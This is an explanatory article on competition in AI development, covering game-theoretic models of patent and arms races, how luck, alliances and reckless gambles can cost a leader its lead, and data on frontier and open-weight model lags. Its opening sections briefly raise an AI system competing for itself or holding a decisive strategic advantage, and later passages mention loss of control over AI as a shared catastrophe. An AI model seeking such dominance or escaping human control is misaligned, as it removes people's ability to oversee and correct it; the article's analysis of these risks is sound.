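# How luck, alliances and destructive gambles can cost the frontrunner its lead in AI competition

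## What does it mean to lead an AI competition, and how can a lead be lost?

An AI competition is a contest in which several parties each try to build more capable artificial intelligence than the others. Most people call it a race, and they usually mean the United States and China, or the few companies that train the largest models. Company heads and officials often argue for speed by saying that whoever gets ahead first will be able to stay ahead. But in similar contests that economists and political scientists have long studied, such as patent races and arms races, the leader does not always win, and sometimes nobody can finish. A rival may happen on something better, weaker rivals may join forces, or one that expects to lose may try something reckless.

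### Competitors and leads

The competitors can be companies or states, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical critique of the case for speed, allows for both. An AI system could also compete for itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on whether an early lead in AI compounds, counts both an AI system and the actor controlling it as possible holders of a dominant position.

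The leader, or frontrunner, is the competitor with the most advanced capability at a given time, and any competitor behind it is a laggard. Analysts also compare competitors' resources (chips, money and staff), which can give a very different picture of the gap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the idea that regulation makes a country lose its lead, puts American AI computing infrastructure at roughly ten times China's, and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. It argues that there is no comparable, lasting gap in capability.

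A third measure is lead time, which is how long a laggard needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. It depends on how fast the laggard moves, so it can shrink without any change in the leader's work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) assumes a lead of two to nine months for a leading AI company, and one to three years if the US government steps in to secure it. These are planning assumptions rather than measurements, but they indicate the timescales people in the field have in mind.

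In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). A lead of any size falls short of this. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have given someone control of the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a temporary lead is supposed to become decisive because, past some point, AI itself would let the leader hold or widen the gap indefinitely. Whether a lead of a few months could be enough is disputed.

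It is hard to tell a very large lead from a decisive one, even in hindsight, and a leader may choose not to use a decisive lead. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. A third thought that American leaders would have refused even a fifty-fifty gamble between hegemony and destruction.

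The outcome of the competition is unipolar if one dominant actor remains at the end, and multipolar if several remain and none can remove the others. The extreme unipolar case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be a conqueror, but a world government that answered to everybody would also fit the definition.

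### Payoffs, equilibrium and the winner-take-all prize

Game theorists describe such a contest by listing each side's options and what each combination of choices is worth to each side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following numbers to set out the view they later argue against, that every major power should race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

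| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Both sides racing is an equilibrium here, because a side that stopped would drop from 2 to 0. If both held back, A could switch to racing and get 4 instead of 3, so that is not an equilibrium. The two sides end up with 2 each although they could have had 3 each, a pattern called the prisoner's dilemma.

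The table also fits a winner-take-all prize, which goes entirely to whoever comes first. If the prize is worth 4, a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 2 on average. Real prizes may be less lopsided, so Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. If the advantage is 0.7, the loser gets 0.3, and if it is 1, the prize is winner-take-all.

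### Three laboratories

An alliance against the leader needs at least three players, so this example uses three laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar, with invented capability scores of 100, 88 and 76. Each gains 2 points a month, so Alder's lead time is six months over Birch and twelve over Cedar.

Suppose Cedar happens to discover a training method that adds 30 points. It jumps from 76 to 106, passing Birch and Alder in one step without first drawing level with either. Economists call this leapfrogging. Alder's twelve-month lead didn't protect it, because that figure was based on Cedar's usual pace. Alder is now three months behind Cedar.

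Alternatively, nobody gets lucky, but Birch and Cedar pool their chips and findings. The joint project starts from Birch's 88 points and gains 4 a month. Alder's lead time falls from six months to three as soon as they sign, and the joint project draws level after six months, at 112 points. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) summarised the position of writers who expect coalitions to offset the frontrunner's technological edge as a matter of course. He argued against relying on coalitions to do this, but later wrote that his original argument had contained a big mistake.

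Cedar might also gamble. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of finishing first if it is careful. If it skips its safety tests and switches on a system it barely understands, it has a 20 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of destroying itself. With a winner-take-all prize of 100, the expected value of being careful is 5 and that of gambling is 20. If every surviving loser kept something worth 30, being careful would be worth 33.5 and gambling still only 20, so Cedar would have no reason to gamble. Alder loses its lead if the gamble succeeds, and it also loses if the gamble fails and the damage spreads beyond Cedar.

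In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress but also a mounting risk, which fell only on the player who chose it. The experiment is therefore evidence about why a player who is behind might gamble, but much weaker evidence about how players behave when one side's accident would ruin both.

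Finally, the competition might reach a standstill. Birch and Cedar can each disable Alder's data centres, and both would do so if Alder came close to a decisive strategic advantage. Alder can also disable theirs. If the attacks would land before any defence was ready, Alder may get to 110 and go no further. It still has the best system of the three, but it can neither win nor safely move ahead. If the standstill lasts, it is a deadlock.

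### Overtaken, stopped, or stepping aside

Cedar's lucky find and the deadlock both prevent Alder from winning, but only the find produces a new leader. That leader may go on to dominate everyone, so the outcome can still be unipolar. In the deadlock, nobody has passed Alder, and the outcome is multipolar. An alliance could produce either result. Birch and Cedar could overtake Alder by building a better system together, or they could just stop Alder by persuading the chip makers not to supply it.

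Alder could also give up its lead by choice. Greenblatt treats lead time as something a leader can spend on safety work. If Alder halts for four months to study its system, Birch climbs to 96, and Alder resumes with a two-month lead. If the work takes six months, Alder loses its entire lead, even though no rival did anything unusual.

Roussel and colleagues give conditions under which a leader would do this even while the laggard races on. In their model two states compete for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. A contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning, gives the frontrunner's chance when both sides behave alike:

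$$P_{win} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in capability and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the technology. With a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls to about 62 percent under the paper's formulas. The frontrunner may accept this because it is still more likely to win, and a win after pausing is safe. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. When the possible catastrophe is bad enough to deter the frontrunner from racing but not the laggard, there is an equilibrium in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion.

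Unlike a pause by one developer, a joint pause can leave every competitor's place unchanged. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of two firms whose research could end in disaster for both, opens with an exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

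### Two meanings of "more to lose"

People often say that a leader will be careful because it has more to lose, but it could lose in two different ways. It could lose its position, either by falling to second place or by coming under somebody else's control. It could also suffer a disaster that hits everyone, such as a loss of control over an AI system, from which being first would not protect it.

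Competitors who fear losing their position have a reason to go faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control over AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. Fear of a common disaster can instead give competitors a reason to stop, at least if the others stop too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm weighs the percentage by which a little more progress would raise all its future profits against the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. If another month adds 5 percent to profits and carries a 2 percent risk of ending them for good, the firm goes on whatever its rival does. Once the risk exceeds the gain, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Large existing profits make a firm more cautious in this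 model, because the same extra million is a smaller percentage of a larger sum.

Roussel and colleagues have both losses in one formula, and the opposite pulls show up as numbers. Let $W$ be the winner's advantage and $C$ the cost of a catastrophe to each side, measured against a safe win worth 1. When its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause as well if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,P_{lose} - 1$$

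where $s$ is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (the paper uses 0.85), $B$ is the boost in speed from racing, equal to $(1-s)/\sigma$, and $P_{lose}$ is the state's chance of losing when both sides behave alike. For two evenly matched states with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner-take-all prize, the right-hand side comes to about 1.6. A catastrophe has to be 1.6 times as bad as victory is good before a joint pause holds. Lower the winner's advantage to 0.7 and the figure drops to about 0.8. For a state to pause while its rival races, the corresponding figures are about 8.9 and 5.9. So the more there is to lose in position, the worse the disaster must be before anyone holds back.

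The exact values deserve little trust, because the paper is a preprint without peer review, the 15 percent risk is a loose reading of expert surveys, and the model has each state choose only once. The direction of the result also depends on what a pause is assumed to mean. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, presents a model in which refraining together becomes an equilibrium once the chance of disaster exceeds the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a pause in the post means that nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody is beaten. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is a slower and safer race that one side still wins. On the post's assumptions, fear of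 losing does harm through mistrust, because a side that stops while the other secretly continues suffers the full loss of being beaten.

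## How likely is a lucky breakthrough to put a trailing competitor in front?

Nobody can predict a lucky find like Cedar's, but we can calculate how often a leader should expect to lose to one if we make a few assumptions about how often breakthroughs come and how many each competitor still needs. Economists have built models of this kind since the late 1970s to study patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention and only the first to make it gets the patent.

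### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

The simplest assumption is that each competitor makes breakthroughs at random moments but at a fixed average rate, $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 a year, a breakthrough comes every two years on average. The chance of at least one within $t$ years is

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

which is 39 percent for the first year. The rate $\lambda$ is a hazard rate that never changes, so a laboratory that has already waited three years in vain still has a 39 percent chance in the fourth.

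When several competitors work independently, the chance that competitor $i$ makes the next breakthrough is its share of the combined rate:

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n}$$

If the leader needs one more breakthrough to finish, a single laggard needs two, and both work at the same rate, the laggard has a 25 percent chance of winning. It has a ½ chance of making the next breakthrough before the leader does and ends the race. The two would then be level, so the laggard would have a ½ chance of winning from there, and ½ × ½ is 25 percent.

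With three laggards, each of the four competitors has a one in four chance of making the next breakthrough. Let $W_k$ be the leader's chance of winning once $k$ of the laggards have made their first breakthrough and need only one more. Working backwards from the case where all four need one:

$$W_3=\tfrac14$$

$$W_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac14W_3=\tfrac{5}{16}$$

$$W_1=\tfrac14+\tfrac24W_2=\tfrac{13}{32}$$

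$$W_0=\tfrac14+\tfrac34W_1=\tfrac{71}{128}\approx 0.55$$

The ¼ at the start of each line is the chance that the leader makes the next breakthrough and wins. The rest of the line covers the cases in which a laggard that needed two breakthroughs now needs one and the race continues. Together, the three laggards win about 45 percent of the time, or about 15 percent each. The leader is still by far the most likely single winner, but the chance that one of the laggards beats it is close to even.

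If the leader works twice as fast as each of the three, it makes the next breakthrough two times in five, and the same steps give it a 76 percent chance. Doubling its speed may take far more than double the resources, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models competing AI laboratories, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. On that assumption, the leader needs four times the research compute of each rival to have that 76 percent chance.

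| Laggards | Leader wins, equal speeds | Laggards win between them | Each laggard wins | Leader wins at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 25% | 89% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 19% | 81% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 15% | 76% |
| 5 | 46% | 54% | 11% | 67% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 6% | 55% |

### Where luck counts for more

The leader's chances also depend on how many breakthroughs remain. If both competitors are equally fast and the leader is one breakthrough ahead, a single laggard wins 25 percent of the time when the leader needs one more, 31 percent when it needs two, and 41 percent when it needs ten. A longer race gives the laggard more time to get lucky, but the leader can get lucky too. When the leader needs two breakthroughs and the laggard three, the next one is as likely to increase the lead to two as to erase it. If the lead increases, the laggard still needs three while the leader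 needs only one, and the laggard wins just 12.5 percent of the time.

AI development may have no finish line, in which case it makes more sense to ask who is in front on a given date. If two laboratories each average one breakthrough a year and one starts a breakthrough behind, the trailing laboratory has a 13 percent chance of being in front after one year and a 31 percent chance after five. Given unlimited time, it is certain to lead at some point. If the leader is twice as fast, the trailing laboratory has a one in four chance of ever being in front.

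Luck matters most when progress comes in a few large steps. Suppose the laggard has twice as far to go as the leader and both move at the same average speed. If the laggard needs two breakthroughs and the leader needs one, the laggard wins 25 percent of the time. If the same distance is divided into smaller steps, eight for the laggard and four for the leader, its chance falls to 11 percent. With twenty steps against ten, it is 3 percent. Over many small improvements luck averages out, so speed and starting position decide the race.

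By contrast, occasional very large breakthroughs help laggards. If one breakthrough in five is worth two steps, a single laggard's chance in the basic race rises from 25 to 30 percent, and the combined chance of three laggards rises from 45 to 53 percent. The leader gains nothing extra from these larger breakthroughs because it needs only one step to win. Only a double step lets a laggard leapfrog the leader, because with single steps it must draw level first.

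So far, each competitor's luck has been independent of the others'. If some ideas instead reach everyone at once, perhaps because a university publishes them, and move every competitor forward by one step, the competitor closest to the finish benefits most. If these shared breakthroughs come as often as each laboratory's private ones, a single laggard's chance falls from 25 to 17 percent. In the extreme case, where the rivals' luck is completely correlated, a firm that is behind has no chance of innovating in the immediate future (Vickers, 1985, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis). It is as if all the firms were digging for the same object at an unknown depth, so whoever has dug deepest must reach it first.

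The effect reverses if the laggards learn what the leader already knows. If a laggard can copy the step it is missing as quickly as it could discover it, its chance of getting ahead rises from 25 to 33 percent. In the ideal form of open source that Gan considers, every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so none can get ahead. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private.

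The fixed rate is probably the weakest assumption for AI, because better AI can speed up AI research. In Gan's calibration, as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every domain, research becomes ten times as fast with the same compute. Suppose that each breakthrough doubles the speed of whoever makes it, and that the leader has already made one more than each laggard. A single laggard then wins 17 percent of the time, and one of three laggards wins 34 percent of the time. These odds are better than against a leader with a permanent twofold speed advantage (11 and 24 percent), because a laggard that makes a breakthrough also speeds up.

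Roussel and colleagues represent all of this with a single number for technological uncertainty. Doubling it cuts the frontrunner's 88 percent chance in the earlier example to 73 percent. They don't derive the number from a count of breakthroughs or rivals, so it is hard to know which value fits the AI industry. The random-arrival model has a similar problem, since nobody knows how many breakthroughs are left or how large they will be.

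### When a small lead makes rivals quit

All these figures are based on the assumption that the laggards keep working. The main objection is that a laboratory far behind would rather save its money, and it can't make a lucky breakthrough once it has stopped trying.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny headstart can drive a rival out of a race. In their first example, two firms pay the same running cost for research, and a firm's chance of discovery rises with its accumulated experience. One firm alone could expect a profit, but both would expect a loss if neither dropped out. If one firm starts earlier, however slightly, the other drops out immediately, even though it might well have made the discovery first had it continued. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the usual mathematical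 symbol for a very small quantity.

To see why, suppose both firms did keep going. The one with more experience would soon reach a stage where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. It would then never quit, so the other firm would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the later starter has no reason to spend anything.

This depends on the early starter always keeping more experience than its rival. In a second example, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can start on the patentable one. A firm with less experience may happen to make the preliminary invention first, which can lift its chance of winning well above its rival's and even drive the former leader out. A follower may therefore stay in for a while, or for the whole race, depending on the costs and the prize. Fudenberg and colleagues write that followers "must have some hope of becoming the favorite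 to remain active", so having some chance of winning isn't enough to keep them in.

Leapfrogging can also happen without a lucky discovery if rivals see each other's progress only after a delay. In the third example, a firm can advance one or two steps per period, and the faster pace costs more than twice as much. A firm two or more steps behind quits, but a firm one step behind may try to catch up before the leader can react, as long as the finish is not too far off. As the delay approaches zero, ε-preemption returns.

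AI companies do keep some of their capabilities to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh followed *Racing to Ruin* with a newer model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which includes a lag between developing a capability and deploying it where the rival can see it. They worry that a longer lag lets a firm that breaks away from a joint slowdown build a larger lead before its rival can respond. So secrecy can help a leader pull away as well as help a trailing firm catch up.

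### How hard competitors try

In these examples, a follower can only quit or continue, with at most two speeds to choose from. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model a race without luck in which two players choose how much effort to make at each turn. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The lead this requires depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each has to go.

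Suppose, with invented numbers, that covering a distance $d$ in one move costs $d^2$ and the prize is worth 100 to each side, so neither can afford to cover more than 10 in one move. The leader is 8 from the finish and the laggard is 12 away. If the laggard moves closer, the leader can finish on its next move for 64, and the laggard loses whatever it spent. The laggard therefore spends nothing, and the leader can take two moves of 4 for a total of only 32. But if the prize were worth 200 to the laggard, it could afford to cover 14 in one move, and whichever side moved first would win.

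*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies races in which progress depends on both luck and how hard each competitor chooses to try. In its main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds much the same in a two-stage race. The leader does more research, and both firms increase their effort if the follower catches up.

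In his thesis, Vickers solved the race in which the leader needs one breakthrough and the laggard two, with each side choosing its own rate of research and the cost rising with the square of that rate. The leader works about one and a half times as hard as the laggard and has a 60 percent chance of making the next breakthrough. The laggard wins the race about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if both sides worked equally hard. For a laggard that needs three breakthroughs to the leader's one, his effort rates imply about 6 percent instead of 12.5. Discouragement therefore reduces the laggard's chance by a fifth when it is one step behind and by about half when it is two steps behind.

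Real people may be less easily discouraged. *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), a laboratory test of the 1987 model, found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The race also did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. If AI companies behaved like these participants, the fixed-rate figures would be more accurate than Vickers's for small gaps. But a company spending billions has more reason to work out its odds than a participant in an experiment.

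### Can a large prize keep laggards in?

In Vickers's race, a larger prize doesn't change the laggard's odds of winning, even though it should make a long shot more worth attempting. Both sides do research at rates proportional to the prize, so if the prize doubles, both work twice as hard and the laggard still wins 20 percent of the time. The laggard also never quits, because a very small research effort costs almost nothing.

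AI laboratories must spend heavily to stay in the race. Suppose a laboratory has to spend $5 billion a year on chips and staff to have any chance of a breakthrough, and breakthroughs come every two years on average, so that the average breakthrough costs $10 billion. In the basic race, where the leader needs one breakthrough and the laggard needs two, the race lasts 18 months on average and costs the laggard $7.5 billion. With a 25 percent chance of winning, the laggard breaks even if the prize is worth $30 billion, or three times the average cost of a breakthrough. The leader needs a prize of only $10 billion. If the prize is between these amounts, the laggard quits and the leader carries on alone. Fudenberg and colleagues' two-stage model gives the same threshold for the laggard to stay in when the two stages have equal costs and success rates and future money counts as much as present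 money.

The threshold rises steeply with distance. The figures below are for a single laggard and a leader that needs one more breakthrough.

| Breakthroughs the laggard needs | Its chance if it stays | Smallest prize that keeps it in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | $30 billion |
| 3 | 12.5% | $70 billion |
| 4 | 6% | $150 billion |
| 5 | 3% | $310 billion |

Adding laggards also raises the prize needed to keep them all in the race. With three, the prize must be at least $50 billion for no laggard ever to want to quit, even one that still needs two breakthroughs when everyone else needs one. The 45 percent figure for three laggards therefore holds only for prizes at least that large. The prize is the difference in value between winning and losing, so a state that fears a rival's victory may stay in at odds that would deter a company.

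Whether a larger prize keeps a trailing firm in the race also depends on whether the leader can respond. In Fudenberg and colleagues' example with delayed information, where progress involves no luck, a larger prize does nothing for a firm two or more steps behind, because the leader can still match whatever it does. They say that a larger prize makes a follower one step behind try harder, but their equations imply the opposite at any given position. Suppose the prize is 100, the slow pace costs 10 and the fast pace costs 25. When the leader has one step left and the follower two, the follower tries to catch up 30 percent of the time. If the prize is 200, it tries only 15 percent of the time, because the leader has more to protect and would always choose the fast pace if the follower still tried 30 percent of the time. A larger prize does lengthen the part of the race in which a follower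 one step behind competes at all. In the random-arrival race, by contrast, a large enough prize keeps laggards competing because the leader cannot undo a lucky discovery that its rival has already made.

Income earned during the race can also keep a laggard in it. If customers cover $4 billion of the laboratory's $5 billion annual cost, the prize needed to keep it in the basic race falls from $30 billion to $6 billion. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind keeps going at full speed in both of the main equilibria, because its profits rise with its own capability and development has no direct cost. Those assumptions rule out discouragement, so the model doesn't test for it. Gan finds that, under certain assumptions about risk, each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, but in that model they all start level, so none is far enough behind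 to be discouraged. Laggards that stay in may also prefer riskier projects, which would change their odds.

In AI, one race may lead to the next. Vickers modelled a series of patent races between two firms, leaving out luck, so each patent goes to the firm willing to pay more for it. When the firms compete fiercely on price, the one with the better technology wins every patent and its lead keeps growing. When competition is milder and no single innovation is too revolutionary, the firm that is behind can have more to gain from the next patent, and the lead keeps changing hands.

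## Do leads in AI shrink or grow over time?

There are now more than three years of data on who led in AI and by how much. The lead has changed hands often, while competitors further back have stayed a roughly constant number of months behind.

### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single number for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

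Epoch's count of seventeen leaders in 28 months is a count of models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI led for all but about three weeks of the fourteen months from 16 April 2025 to the end of June 2026. Four of its models led one after another until Google's Gemini 3 Pro took over on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released a model that beat OpenAI's previous best, but on the same day OpenAI released one that scored 0.3 points higher.

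Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even when the margin of error is far larger than the difference. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00, with margins of error of several points on both. Epoch also recalculates old scores when it adds new benchmarks. In the edition Epoch used in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.63 points, enough to have led for two weeks in February and March. In the later edition, it had 155.07 points and had never led.

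Other companies have led since then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis.

### How far behind the others are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The strongest models are closed, so the best open-weight model gives an idea of how far capabilities have spread beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026 open-weight models were four months behind the world's best model on average. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the world's best model was last not significantly better. This test is lenient because Epoch resampled the benchmark scores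 many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

The average gap was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which agrees better with the stricter test. Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

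Epoch AI calculated from data up to late 2025 that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap was never less than four months and reached 14 before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is largely the same gap as the one between open-weight and closed models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it did about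 as well as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's figure is backward-looking. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February on the short tasks. But in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The Decoder reported that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

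Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has two newer estimates, one from its own cyber index and one from a benchmark that tests reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Comparison | Period or date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight and closed, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
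| Chinese and American, general index | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed, AISI cyber tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight and closed, AISI cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed, Epoch cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

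Estimates can be compared over time only if they come from the same test. Compared this way, the general lag grew by a month and the cyber lag shrank by two or three months, but neither change is large relative to the uncertainty.

### Why followers keep up

These lags are short for competitors with so little computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

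Knowledge leaks from leaders to followers. Researchers publish ideas, and when they change employers, they take what they know with them, including which experiments failed. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the finished model without training it. Even if nothing leaks, the second company to build something already knows that it is possible, and can usually buy better chips for the same money.

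Companies can also copy from a stronger model's outputs through distillation, in which they send the model a large number of questions and train their own model to give similar answers. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes this as converting part of an expensive process of discovery into a cheaper learning problem. It adds that distillation does not explain all of China's lead in open models, since Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers and substantial compute. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want Washington to regulate distillation.

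Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that another reason for the small gap is that much of the progress now comes after a model is released, when companies fine-tune it further or give it more time to work on each problem. This presumably costs less than training a new model from scratch.

A follower that copies the leader can stay a steady distance behind even if its own research is much slower. Suppose that Alder, the leading laboratory in the earlier example, still gains 2 points a month. Birch gains only 1 point a month from its own research, but it also copies a tenth of the remaining gap each month. When Alder is 12 points ahead, Birch gains 2.2 points and gets closer. The gap settles at 10 points, where Birch gains 1 point a month from copying and so matches Alder's pace, five months behind. If Alder makes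 copying half as effective, the gap settles at 20 points, or ten months. If Alder stops the copying completely, Birch falls another point behind every month.

Copying alone can't put Birch ahead of Alder, however fast Birch copies, because it would have nothing left to copy once it caught up. To overtake Alder, Birch needs something of its own, such as faster research or a lucky breakthrough.

### DeepSeek-R1

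In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI wrote at the time that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek had built R1 under American export controls, and many people concluded that a lead in AI could vanish overnight.

A lucky breakthrough like Cedar's should have taken R1 to a level that nobody else had reached, but R1 never led Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1 was at the top from December 2024, before R1 came out, until late March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it.

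Imitation fits the dates better. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, so the industry had known for four months that the approach worked when DeepSeek released its own. DeepSeek may have worked out the method independently, learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, or both, and the dates don't show which. The low cost looks most like DeepSeek's own discovery.

Release timing also made DeepSeek look closer than it was. OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2 came within half a point of o3's score on 1 December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release and more than eleven months after its announcement. The longer figure may overstate the gap, because OpenAI could have improved o3 between announcing and releasing it.

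R1's practical effect was also smaller than the reaction to it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic made its fortune from. So R1 is good evidence that a follower with fewer chips can quickly reach a level someone else has already reached, but poor evidence that it can get ahead.

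### What public scores leave out

All of these lags compare released models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate may understate the gap. Suppose Alder tests every system for four months before releasing it, while Birch releases every system immediately. Alder's best system is at 100 points, but its best public system is at 92. Birch's best system is at 88, so Birch looks two months behind but is actually six.

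According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. Epoch's 352 days don't include that time. Adding all seven months would overstate OpenAI's lead, because Claude 3 Opus must also have existed for a while before Anthropic released it.

Some companies now sell their strongest capabilities only to selected customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone with a paid subscription can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Outsiders know that these models exist, but they may not know about everything a laboratory uses internally,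 and that uncertainty makes agreements to slow down harder to reach.

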